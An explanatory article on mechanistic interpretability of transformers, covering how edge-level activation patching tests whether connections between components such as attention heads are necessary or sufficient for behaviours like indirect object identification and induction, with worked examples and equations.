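# Testing whether a connection between transformer components is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour

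## Components, connections and interventions in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most recent work concerns transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. One of the field's main products is the *circuit*, a claim that certain components of a model, joined by certain connections, produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components or learned features, and its edges are the flow of information between them.

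Researchers test such a claim with an intervention, changing what passes along a connection while the model runs and measuring how the behaviour responds. A connection is *necessary* if the behaviour weakens when that connection alone carries the wrong information. It is *sufficient* if the behaviour returns when that connection alone, or a stated set of connections, carries the right information. Both tests depend on how a transformer adds up its internal signals and on experimental conventions that most of the literature shares.

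A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called *logits*, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Researchers have worked out more circuits in GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, than in any other language model. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) describes it as having 117 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads* followed by one *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP. The largest current models are thousands of times bigger but have recognisably the same parts.

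### The residual stream

For every token, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as an *embedding* of the token and its position. Each head and each MLP then computes an output from the vector and adds it back to the vector. This running total is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every component reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the total into logits.

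Since components only ever add, the input to any component is a sum of everything that came before it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, build their definition of an edge on this. If $z_u$ is the output of component $u$, the input to a later component $v$ is

$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u .$$

Each term of the sum is one edge. The component $u$ that wrote the term is the *sender*, and the component $v$ that reads it is the *receiver*. All edge tests rely on swapping one term in one receiver's input while leaving the same term in place for every other receiver.

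The sum includes near and far senders alike, so a head in the first layer has an edge to a head in the twelfth just as it has one to a head in the second. The running model stores only the total of these terms, so the edges are a way of decomposing the computation and have no separate counterpart in the software. Long edges seem to matter in practice. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a graph of links between GPT-2's heads in which the median link spans five layers, compared with four for all the pairs that could have been linked.

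### What a receiver does with its input

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It reads the residual stream three times, through three different matrices:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s .$$

The *query* $q_t$ comes from the token $t$ where the head will write. The *keys* $k_s$ and *values* $v_s$ come from token $t$ itself and the tokens before it. The head compares the query with every key, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, the *attention pattern*:

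$$A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector, and $W_O$ maps the weighted sum of values back into the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them.

One sender can therefore affect a head through its query, key or value, and edge-level work usually counts these as three separate edges. If the sender affects only the value, the head's attention pattern stays the same but the information it moves changes. If the sender affects the query or key, the attention pattern changes, and because the weights sum to one, more attention to one token means less for the others. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads linked through the value behave much like a single combined head,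 but heads linked through the query or key cannot be reduced this way.

An MLP has one input, the total at its own token, and moves nothing between tokens. It reads that total after the heads of its own layer have added to it. In GPT-2 it computes

$$m(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is GELU, a smooth curve that stays close to zero for clearly negative inputs and passes clearly positive ones almost unchanged. Up to the point where $\sigma$ applies, the senders' contributions stay separate. Afterwards they do not. Take a neuron, one row of $W_1$, to which some sender contributes $+1$. If the other senders have brought it to $-3$, the extra unit changes the neuron's output by about $0.04$. If they have brought it to $+1$, the same unit changes the output by about $1.1$. The effect of an edge into an MLP thus depends on what the other edges carry at the time.

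*Layer normalisation* complicates the analysis of every receiver. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Elhage and colleagues show that all of this except the division amounts to a fixed linear map plus a constant, which an analyst can fold into the neighbouring weights. The standard deviation depends on the whole sum, so replacing one sender's term changes the divisor and slightly rescales every other sender's contribution to that receiver. Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every normalisation layer from each of the GPT-2 models, which increased cross-entropy loss by only 0.03 for the largest, GPT-2 XL. An edge in such a model contributes exactly its own term, though the model differs slightly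 from the one OpenAI trained.

Newer architectures modify attention and MLPs. Barez and colleagues list grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, and gated MLPs. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a single key edge may feed a whole group of heads. In a gated MLP, one function of the input multiplies another.

### How many edges there are

The number of edges depends on how finely one draws the graph. A common graph of GPT-2 small has 157 senders: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Each head receives from every sender in earlier layers through its three inputs, which gives 31,320 edges. Another 1,014 edges go to the MLPs and 157 to the final output, for a total of 32,491, the figure that Hanna and colleagues use. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* counts only connections between heads, which gives 28,512 candidates, of which 1,051 passed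 its statistical test.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, instead give each token position its own set of nodes. Every edge then appears once per position, and further edges link each head to the earlier tokens it reads from, so the number of edges grows with the length of the prompt. The larger graph is justified because an edge can help at one token and hurt at another, and summing its scores over positions lets these effects cancel. When they ranked GPT-2 small's edges with and without this cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% in a control that applied one method to different samples of data.

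*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that exhaustive testing takes one run of the model per edge, which is slow even for GPT-2 small. Many studies therefore use gradients to estimate the effects of all edges in a handful of runs, then check the resulting circuit.

### A task, its corrupted twin and a measure

The best-studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced as a circuit problem. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects that are each one token long, so that corresponding words fall at the same token positions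 in prompts from the same template.

A run of the model on such a prompt is the *clean run*. The *corrupted run* uses a matched prompt without the information that decides the answer. Wang and colleagues keep the template and put in three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical and still contains names, but no name recurs, so nothing in it singles out one of them as the recipient.

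Hanna and colleagues use a twin prompt that removes less information, changing only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". The model then gives Mary and John about the same probability. The choice of twin matters because comparing two runs can reveal only components whose activity differs between them. For example, a head that only registers the first "Mary" has the same output in the clean run and the run with "Sally", so detecting it requires a different twin, such as the prompt with three new names.

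Most IOI studies score the model's answer by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability averages only 49% because many other words can follow "gave a drink to", and the logit difference does not take those words into account.

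Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. Anything that raises the logits of both names equally cancels out, so the score isolates the choice between them. It also changes nearly in proportion to what components add to the residual stream. Probability does not, because a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. However, the logit difference rises when the wrong name's logit falls as well as when the right name's logit rises, so an intervention that merely damages a model already leaning towards the wrong name can appear to restore the correct behaviour. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

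### Replacing a component's output

In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the other prompt and replaces one component's output with the saved value. Everything downstream is recomputed, and the change in logit difference measures the effect of the swap. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the model needs that component's information, while patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether the information is enough to restore the answer. To compare results across tasks, Hanna and colleagues rescale them as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the score after the intervention, $b$ the clean score and $b'$ the corrupted one, so that 1 means fully clean behaviour and 0 fully corrupted.

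Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate how the choice of second prompt determines which components patching identifies. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", patching in values from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while patching in values from an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that track the language.

To knock out a component, researchers replace its output with one of three values. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero, which removes everything the component contributes, including any constant that later components rely on. *Mean ablation* inserts the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they have in common. *Resample ablation* inserts the component's output on another prompt, usually the corrupted twin, which removes only what differs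 between the two prompts.

Wang and colleagues first replaced activations with zeros and got noisy results, so they switched to means taken over prompts with three unrelated names. Means over the IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which is true of every IOI prompt and which the task depends on. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, arguing that zeros and means both push the model too far from any state it could reach. A resampled value is one the component has produced on some prompt, though inserting it into a clean run still creates a combination that no single prompt would produce. The choice of replacement value can change which edges a search keeps.

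With any of these values, patching a component changes its output everywhere that output is read. A head in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, counting layers from 0, has 150 outgoing edges: 5 to MLPs, 144 to the query, key and value inputs of 48 later heads, and 1 to the final output. If the logit difference falls after the head is patched, that does not show which of the 150 edges carried the signal.

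## The two edge tests and how they differ from ablating a component

To test one of those 150 edges, an experimenter changes the head's contribution to one receiver's input and leaves its contribution to the other 149 unchanged. The experimenter makes this change in a clean run to test necessity and in a corrupted run to test sufficiency.

### Cutting an edge and restoring an edge

Let $z_u$ be the sender's output on the clean prompt and $\tilde z_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. For the necessity test, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and, at the receiver $v$ only, adds the difference between the two outputs:

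$$x_v \;\longrightarrow\; x_v + (\tilde z_u - z_u).$$

The clean term in the sum cancels and the corrupted term takes its place, while all other components still read $z_u$. The receiver computes its output from the edited input and everything after it runs normally, so the change in the receiver's output reaches all of the receiver's own readers. The *necessity* of the edge is the score that the model loses,

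$$N_{u\to v} = b - m_{\text{cut}},$$

where $b$ is the score of the clean run and $m_{\text{cut}}$ the score of the edited one.

The sufficiency test starts from the corrupted prompt and makes the opposite edit:

$$\tilde x_v \;\longrightarrow\; \tilde x_v + (z_u - \tilde z_u), \qquad S_{u\to v} = m_{\text{restored}} - b'.$$

Here $\tilde x_v$ is the receiver's input in the corrupted run and $b'$ is that run's score. Dividing $N$ or $S$ by the gap $b-b'$ gives the share of the behaviour that the edge accounts for.

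If the receiver is an attention head, the edit goes into only one of its three inputs, the query, the key or the value.

Much of the literature calls patching corrupted values into a clean run *noising* and patching clean values into a corrupted run *denoising*, for both components and edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of associating noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric, and that a positive result in one direction does not imply a positive result in the other.

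### A component and its edges

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) formally defines patching a component and patching an edge, and notes that replacing a component's output is equivalent to patching every edge that leaves it. Ablating a component therefore cuts all of its outgoing edges at once, and the combined effect need not equal the sum of the effects of cutting each edge separately. If two edges are redundant, for example, cutting either one alone may not hurt performance, while cutting both hurts it a lot.

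Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that look the same when you patch whole components. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also reads A and boosts or dampens the result. Patching either A or B changes the output in both circuits. Cutting the edge from A to the output distinguishes them, because only the second circuit has that edge.

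A small network shows how far the measurements can diverge. A sender A has three receivers:

- B, which multiplies A by another input D, so $B = A \times D$
- C, which takes the larger of A and another input E, so $C = \max(A, E)$
- the output, whose score is $2B + C + 0.5A$

A, D and E all equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean score is $2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5$ and the corrupted score is 0.

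Ablating A in the clean run sets B to 0, but C stays at 1 because E is still 1. The score falls by 2.5, to 1. Cutting only the edge from A to B lowers the score by 2, since B drops to 0 and nothing else changes. Cutting only the edge from A to C doesn't change the score, again because of E, and cutting only the edge from A to the output lowers it by 0.5.

Starting from the corrupted run reverses the first two results. Restoring A→B gains nothing, because B is now $1 \times 0$. Restoring A→C gains 1, because the maximum of 1 and 0 is 1. Restoring the direct edge gains 0.5, the same amount lost by cutting it.

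| Edge | Score lost when cut in the clean run | Score gained when restored in the corrupted run | Score gained when restored with only A ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A→C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A→output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three (A as a whole) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Ablating A alone shows that it accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 points, which might lead an analyst to conclude that C plays no part in how A works. An analyst who only restored edges in the corrupted run would conclude that the link to B is irrelevant, though it is the largest one in the clean model. In this network, the losses from the single edges happen to add up to the loss from ablating A, because B and C do not read each other and the score adds them.

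### Three experiments that all go by "sufficiency"

The middle and last columns of the table come from different experiments. For the last column, the experimenter ablates only A, which leaves D and E clean and the score at 1, and then gives the clean value of A back to one receiver. Restoring A→B now gains 2, because D is clean and the product is 1 again. Restoring A→B therefore recovers the behaviour when only the sender is ablated, but not in a fully corrupted run, so a report of sufficiency has to specify the starting run.

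Restoring an edge in a run with only A ablated shows how much of the damage travelled through that edge. The gains match the necessity column here, but they need not. Suppose instead that B and C both copied A and the output took the larger of the two. Cutting either edge would leave the output unchanged, while ablating A would remove its whole contribution. Restoring either edge after that ablation would recover all of it.

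The remaining experiment keeps a whole set of edges clean and corrupts the rest, which is complement ablation. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, writes it with a gate $g_{uv}$ on every edge, equal to 1 if the edge is in the set and 0 if not:

$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \big[\, g_{uv}\, z_u + (1-g_{uv})\, \tilde z_u \,\big].$$

Once several gates are closed, $z_u$ has to mean whatever the sender computes in the edited run. That is its clean output only if none of the closed gates upstream affects it. In the example, an edge set has to include the links into the output as well as those out of A:

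| Edges kept clean | Score |
|---|---|
| A→C | 0 |
| A→C, C→output | 1 |
| A→B, B→output | 0 |
| A→B, D→B, B→output | 2 |
| All seven except E→C | 3.5 |
| All seven except A→C | 3.5 |

Restoring A→C in the corrupted run gained 1, but keeping A→C as the only clean edge gives 0, because the output then reads the corrupted value of C. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words into the answer. In a corrupted run, it is enough to restore the edges that carry "Nobel" into the head and "Peace" into the neuron, because the head then recomputes its output and passes it to the neuron. If the experimenter corrupts every edge outside a chosen set (complement ablation), the set must also include the edge from the head to the neuron.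 Restoring needs only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of edges that intercepts every route, whereas complement ablation needs every edge along each route.

These experiments are easy to confuse, as a survey by Barez and colleagues shows. One formula in the survey measures a component's sufficiency by replacing the activations of all other components with reference values. The appendix also defines sufficiency as the component being the only active one, but tests it by patching the component's clean activation into a corrupted run. For A in the example, the formula gives 0.5, because B and C stay at their corrupted values and only the direct edge contributes. The appendix's test gives 1.5, because C recomputes from the restored A.

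### Receivers that behave like AND and receivers that behave like OR

B in the example works like an AND gate, since it needs both of its inputs, and C works like an OR gate, since either input is enough. Edges into AND-like receivers tend to be necessary but not sufficient, and edges into OR-like receivers tend to be sufficient but not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising finds all the inputs of an AND in one sweep and denoising finds all the inputs of an OR.

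Attention heads can combine inputs in a way that resembles either an AND or an OR. The score that a head gives to an earlier token is the product of a query and a key, so a sender that supplies the query and a sender that supplies the key form something close to an AND. Restoring only the query in a corrupted run leaves it without a matching key. Softmax can produce something close to an OR. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and each of two senders adds 4 to the correct token's attention score. That token's attention weight is 0.9997 with both senders, 0.982 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Cutting one edge lowers the weight by 0.02 (the necessity test), and restoring one edge raises it by 0.48 (the sufficiency test).

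Philosophers of causation call the OR case overdetermination, meaning that an effect has two causes, each enough by itself. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that intervening on one cause at a time misses such causes systematically, so repeating the experiment does not help as it would with random error. In language models, the second cause often only partly compensates for losing the first. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate when an earlier one stops working. In that work, the later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A necessity test would usually still detect the remaining 30%, but it would understate the edge's effect.

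The gap between the two tests has a name in the statistics of causal mediation. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising a component measures its effect through its own paths plus an *interaction* term, while denoising measures only the former. The interaction is the necessity minus the sufficiency:

$$N - S = b - m_{\text{cut}} - m_{\text{restored}} + b'.$$

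The difference is positive for an AND gate and negative for an OR gate. In the example, it is $2.5 - 1.5 = 1$ for A as a whole. For the individual edges, it is $+2$ for A→B, $-1$ for A→C and 0 for A→output, so the effects of the two gates partly cancel in the component's total.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the interaction equals $\delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$, where $\delta_M$ is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the score (its matrix of second derivatives) between the runs. The interaction therefore vanishes if everything downstream is linear and is small if the two prompts are nearly alike. This fits advice from Heimersheim and Nanda. They suggest small differences between prompts for exploratory work because these make denoising more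 sensitive and noising less so. Denoising gains sensitivity because a narrow corruption leaves more of an AND gate's other inputs intact.

In GPT-2 small, the choice of prompt changes which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked its 144 heads by both tests. On a subject–verb agreement task whose two prompts differ in one word, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with the three-name prompt was 0.15.

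A head's sufficiency and necessity can differ widely. Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output, had the largest sufficiency of any head, 2.575 in logit difference, but a necessity of only 0.294. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name had sufficiencies near zero, but all ranked in the top 26 for necessity.

The sign of the interaction is weaker evidence about wiring than the gate picture suggests. Four backup heads had negative interactions, as an OR would produce, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were running, so those three were not the other input to the OR. Two heads had positive interactions, as an AND would produce, even though they push the model towards the wrong name. These measurements are all on whole heads, so each one sums over up to hundreds of edges.

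### Sorting edges into gates

If noising finds AND edges and denoising finds OR edges, running both tests should distinguish them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. It adds a third gate, the ADDER, a receiver that sums its inputs, so each edge contributes independently and both tests detect it. In the example, the edge from A to the output belongs to an ADDER.

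They illustrate the gates with a one-layer model in which two heads each add 1 to the input $x$ of a receiver. For the AND gate, the receiver computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the result is 1 when both heads are on and 0 otherwise. For the OR gate, it computes $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which is 1 when at least one head is on and 0 otherwise. For the ADDER, they use $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and raise one head's contribution to 1.5.

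Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of circuit search on this model. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, removes edges one at a time and keeps each removal if the output barely changes. Edge Pruning learns a mask over all edges by gradient descent. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect from a gradient. With noising, all three found both edges of the AND and the ADDER. On the OR gate, ACDC and Edge Pruning each found one edge, which depended on the search order and the mask's starting values, respectively. Attribution patching found neither, because its gradient comes from the clean run, where $x = 2$ and the function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat, so the estimated effect of each edge is zero. With denoising, the results for the AND and OR gates swapped, so the searches found only one edge of the AND or neither.

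Their method searches for a circuit once with noising and once with denoising, then compares the two circuits. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit are labelled AND, edges that appear only in the denoising circuit are labelled OR, and edges in both are labelled ADDER. To check the labels on GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. For AND gates, removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge changed it very little, and for ADDER gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one.

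Chen and colleagues then compared the combined circuits with noising-only circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on indirect object identification and two other tasks. Removing the combined circuit did more damage, as expected if the noising-only circuit includes only half of each OR gate. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. At 1,000 edges on indirect object identification, noising-only circuits from Edge Pruning differed from each other by about 90 edges more than the combined ones did. On their own, though, the combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising-only circuits. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes the advantage hard to demonstrate, and describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

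In the circuits for indirect object identification, the senders into an AND gate usually had different functions, while the senders into an OR gate almost always had the same function. This fits the idea that AND gates combine different information and OR gates hold spare copies. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

The labels depend on the cutoffs. If the noising circuit is allowed many more edges than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger circuit and the method will label them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, which they found kept mislabelling acceptable. The proportions of the three types also depend on the search algorithm. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of each, while Edge Pruning returned far more ADDER edges, so the proportions reflect the algorithms as much as GPT-2. Real receivers are graded,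 like the softmax above, so many edges lie between the types.

### When every patch flips the answer and no ablation does

A theorem in Khemais (2026), *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, describes an extreme disagreement that can occur without gates. Each component of the model adds a number to a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. The simplest case has two components. On prompt P each contributes 1, so the score is 2. On prompt Q each contributes $-\tfrac12$, so the score is $-1$ and the model gives the other answer.

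Patching either component's value from P into the run on Q changes the score to $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, which flips the answer. Deleting either component from the run on Q leaves a score of $-\tfrac12$, which does not flip it. The results differ because a patch moves the score by the *difference* between the component's contributions on the two prompts, here 1.5, while a deletion moves it by the contribution on the current prompt alone, here 0.5. Neither quantity limits the other. Khemais shows that the same construction works for two or more components, with a constant added to the score.

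Deletion in this theorem corresponds to zero ablation, not to resampling from the other prompt. Resampling would make the two movements equal, because putting one component's Q value into the run on P lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, again a change of 1.5. The answer still does not flip, because the score stays above zero. Someone who recorded only the model's answer would find each component sufficient and neither necessary, and would conclude that this is an OR gate. Measuring the logit difference would show that it is an ADDER. The theorem concerns components, but each one here has a single outgoing edge, to the output, so the theorem applies equally to edges of that kind.

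### Single edges and whole sets

A circuit can be indispensable even if each of its edges fails the necessity test. Senthil Kumar's experiments on four behaviours in eight models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen3-4B, show how common this is. He trained small adjustments to each model so that fewer edges could support the behaviour. His graphs treat all the heads of a layer as one receiver, which gives 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small and 43,993 for Qwen3-4B.

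Removing a whole trained-down circuit for indirect object identification, with the rest of the graph intact, reduced accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. Removing the same number of random edges reduced it only to 0.98. But when the edges of these circuits were switched off one at a time, the median share of edges whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 5 points ranged from 2.5% to 15% across the four behaviours. For circuits of matching accuracy in the original, unadjusted models, the median share was zero. Accuracy is a coarse measure, so edges below the threshold may still have small effects.

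He also cut edges in pairs, 169,476 times in all, and every circuit contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. The median number of such partners was 7.4 per edge. For 19 circuits of at most 13 edges, he tested every subset. Eleven of them had no smaller subset that still worked. In the worst case, the search had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough. Testing every subset is infeasible for a circuit of 400 edges, which has $2^{400}$ subsets.

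Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly found that the effects of ablating different heads do not add up. Ablating the 26 heads in the published circuit for indirect object identification lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name.

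An edge's importance also depends on whether one removes it from the model or from a circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) compares the two on four tasks and finds that whenever an edge mattered to the model, it mattered to the circuit too. An edge can matter to the circuit without mattering to the model, because a search that minimises the number of edges tends to discard backups. In the worked example, the six-edge set without E→C reproduces the full score of 3.5. Cutting A→C leaves the full network's score unchanged but lowers that circuit's score by 1, because E→C is no longer there to compensate. The six-edge set without A→C also reproduces 3.5, so a search may return either. Bayat Makou and colleagues say this is why small changes in the input can lead a search to different circuits for the same computation.

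### Testing edges quickly

*AtP* (2024), a paper on fast approximations to patching, notes that testing edges one at a time takes even more runs than testing components one at a time. Two properties of the residual stream keep the compute for a single test low and let us patch any set of edges in one run.

The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every sender's output in one array. For GPT-2 small that is 157 senders with 768 numbers each, or about 120,000 numbers per token. During the run on the clean prompt, a second array collects the senders' current outputs. When the computation reaches a receiver, the program subtracts the second array from the first, multiplies each sender's row by 1 if its edge is to be cut and by 0 if not, and adds up the rows. The result goes into the receiver's input:

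$$x_v \;\longrightarrow\; x_v + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} (1-g_{uv})(\tilde z_u - z_u).$$

This works for senders in any earlier layer, because a change in a sender's output changes the receiver's input sum by the same amount. The edit has to happen before the receiver's own normalisation, which then rescales the edited sum. When there is more than one cut, the experimenter needs to subtract the sender's *current* output rather than a stored clean one, because an earlier cut may have changed what the sender produces. For the sufficiency test, the experimenter swaps the prompts and stores the clean outputs instead.

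The gates $g_{uv}$ form one row per receiver, so a GPU can apply them in a single multiplication, however many edges the experiment cuts. When testing the edges into one late receiver in turn, an experimenter can also store the outputs of the layers before it and rerun only the rest.

Treating the gates as continuous numbers gives access to gradients. With all gates open, the slope of the score with respect to $g_{uv}$ is

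$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial g_{uv}} = (z_u - \tilde z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v},$$

which is the straight-line estimate of the edge's necessity. Barez and colleagues note that attribution patching gets this number for all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is only as good as the straight line, and it is exactly at OR-like receivers, where the clean run sits on a flat part of the curve, that it goes wrong. Gradient descent on the gates is also how Edge Pruning learns its masks.

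### One edge or one path

An edge test changes what one receiver reads, but the receiver passes its altered output to everything that reads it. A path test follows a single route to the output. The two tests give the same result if the receiver has only one reader, as B does in the worked example. Suppose another component F copies B and adds 1 times its value to the score, which raises the clean score to 4.5. Cutting the edge A→B now lowers the score by 3, because both B and F drop to 0. Corrupting only the path A→B→output lowers it by 2, and corrupting only the path A→B→F→output lowers it by 1.

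Papers do not use "edge" and "path" consistently. Barez and colleagues call the single-edge test path patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda use the same term for letting a patch affect a single target component. In their work on indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues count every route between two heads that passes only through MLPs as part of the direct connection, so one of their paths contains many edges.

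Edge cuts can often reproduce a path test. To corrupt only the path A→B→output, the experimenter cuts A→B and freezes F at its clean value, so the output receives the altered B while F's contribution stays the same. Wang and colleagues freeze heads this way in a four-pass procedure.

Freezing doesn't work when a test needs two versions of one component, each computed from a different mix of clean and corrupted inputs. Suppose the output should receive B computed from the corrupted A and the clean D, while F should receive B computed from the clean A and the corrupted D. The stored runs contain only the fully clean and fully corrupted B, and a single new run computes only one mixture. The experimenter therefore has to copy the graph into separate paths and give each path its own B.

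## Induction: a previous-token head to an induction head's key

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested an account of *induction* by copying a model's graph into separate paths. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued before, and it is one of the simplest behaviours that depends on an edge between two heads. For example, GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan". If a text has mentioned Nathan and "N" comes up again, the model becomes much more confident that "athan" will follow.

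### The mechanism and the three claims

Elhage and colleagues explained induction in terms of two attention heads. The repeated token A first appears at position $j-1$, followed by B at position $j$. A appears again at position $i$, where the model has to predict the next token.

1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. At position $j$ it writes a vector that records that the previous token was A.
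2. An *induction head* in a later layer forms a query from the A at position $i$. The key at position $j$ contains the record of A, so the two match and the head attends to $j$.
3. The induction head reads B through its value and raises B's logit.

The induction head's value and query need only the token embeddings, but its key needs the previous-token head's output, because the embedding of B contains no information about the preceding token.

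Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this connection in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, trained on web text. Based on attention patterns, head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) appeared to be the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 appeared to be induction heads. The model adds positional information only to queries and keys, not to the residual stream, so each embedding encodes only its token's identity. The layer-1 heads feed only into the final output, so an edge into one of them is equivalent to the path through it to the output.

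They split the account into three claims about the inputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6:

- The value depends only on the embedding of the token at $j$.
- The query depends only on the embedding of the token at $i$.
- The key depends only on head 0.0, which may itself read the token at $j$ or any earlier one.

### Copying the graph

Their method, which generalises the path patching between heads that Wang and colleagues had introduced, starts by writing the model so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each adding its output to the running total:

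$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

The input occurs four times, once for each path. Giving each occurrence its own label produces

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 ,$$

which equals $G(x)$ when all four arguments are $x$. To test the claim that $f_1$ makes no use of $f_0$, the experimenter sets $x_3$ to another text and leaves the rest alone. Layer $f_0$ then runs twice, on the original text for the output and on the other text for $f_1$, and no freezing is necessary.

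A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. Those paths receive the original text $x_r$, and all other paths receive $x_c$, here a random sample from the same data. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

All the unimportant paths use the same other text, partly to avoid giving later components values the model never produces. Suppose three heads always write the same number as each other, either $+1$ or $-1$, and a later component reads their mean. The mean is normally $+1$ or $-1$, and it stays so with one shared text, but with three different texts it can be $\tfrac13$. Sharing also means that an unimportant component stays unimportant when it is split into parts that add up to it, and that two paths which always cancel count as unimportant together. It also reduces computation, since the program can store and reuse its results on that text.

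### Average unexplained effect and proportion explained

The score is based on the model's loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual next token. For a hypothesis $H$, the *average unexplained effect* is the average size of the change in loss:

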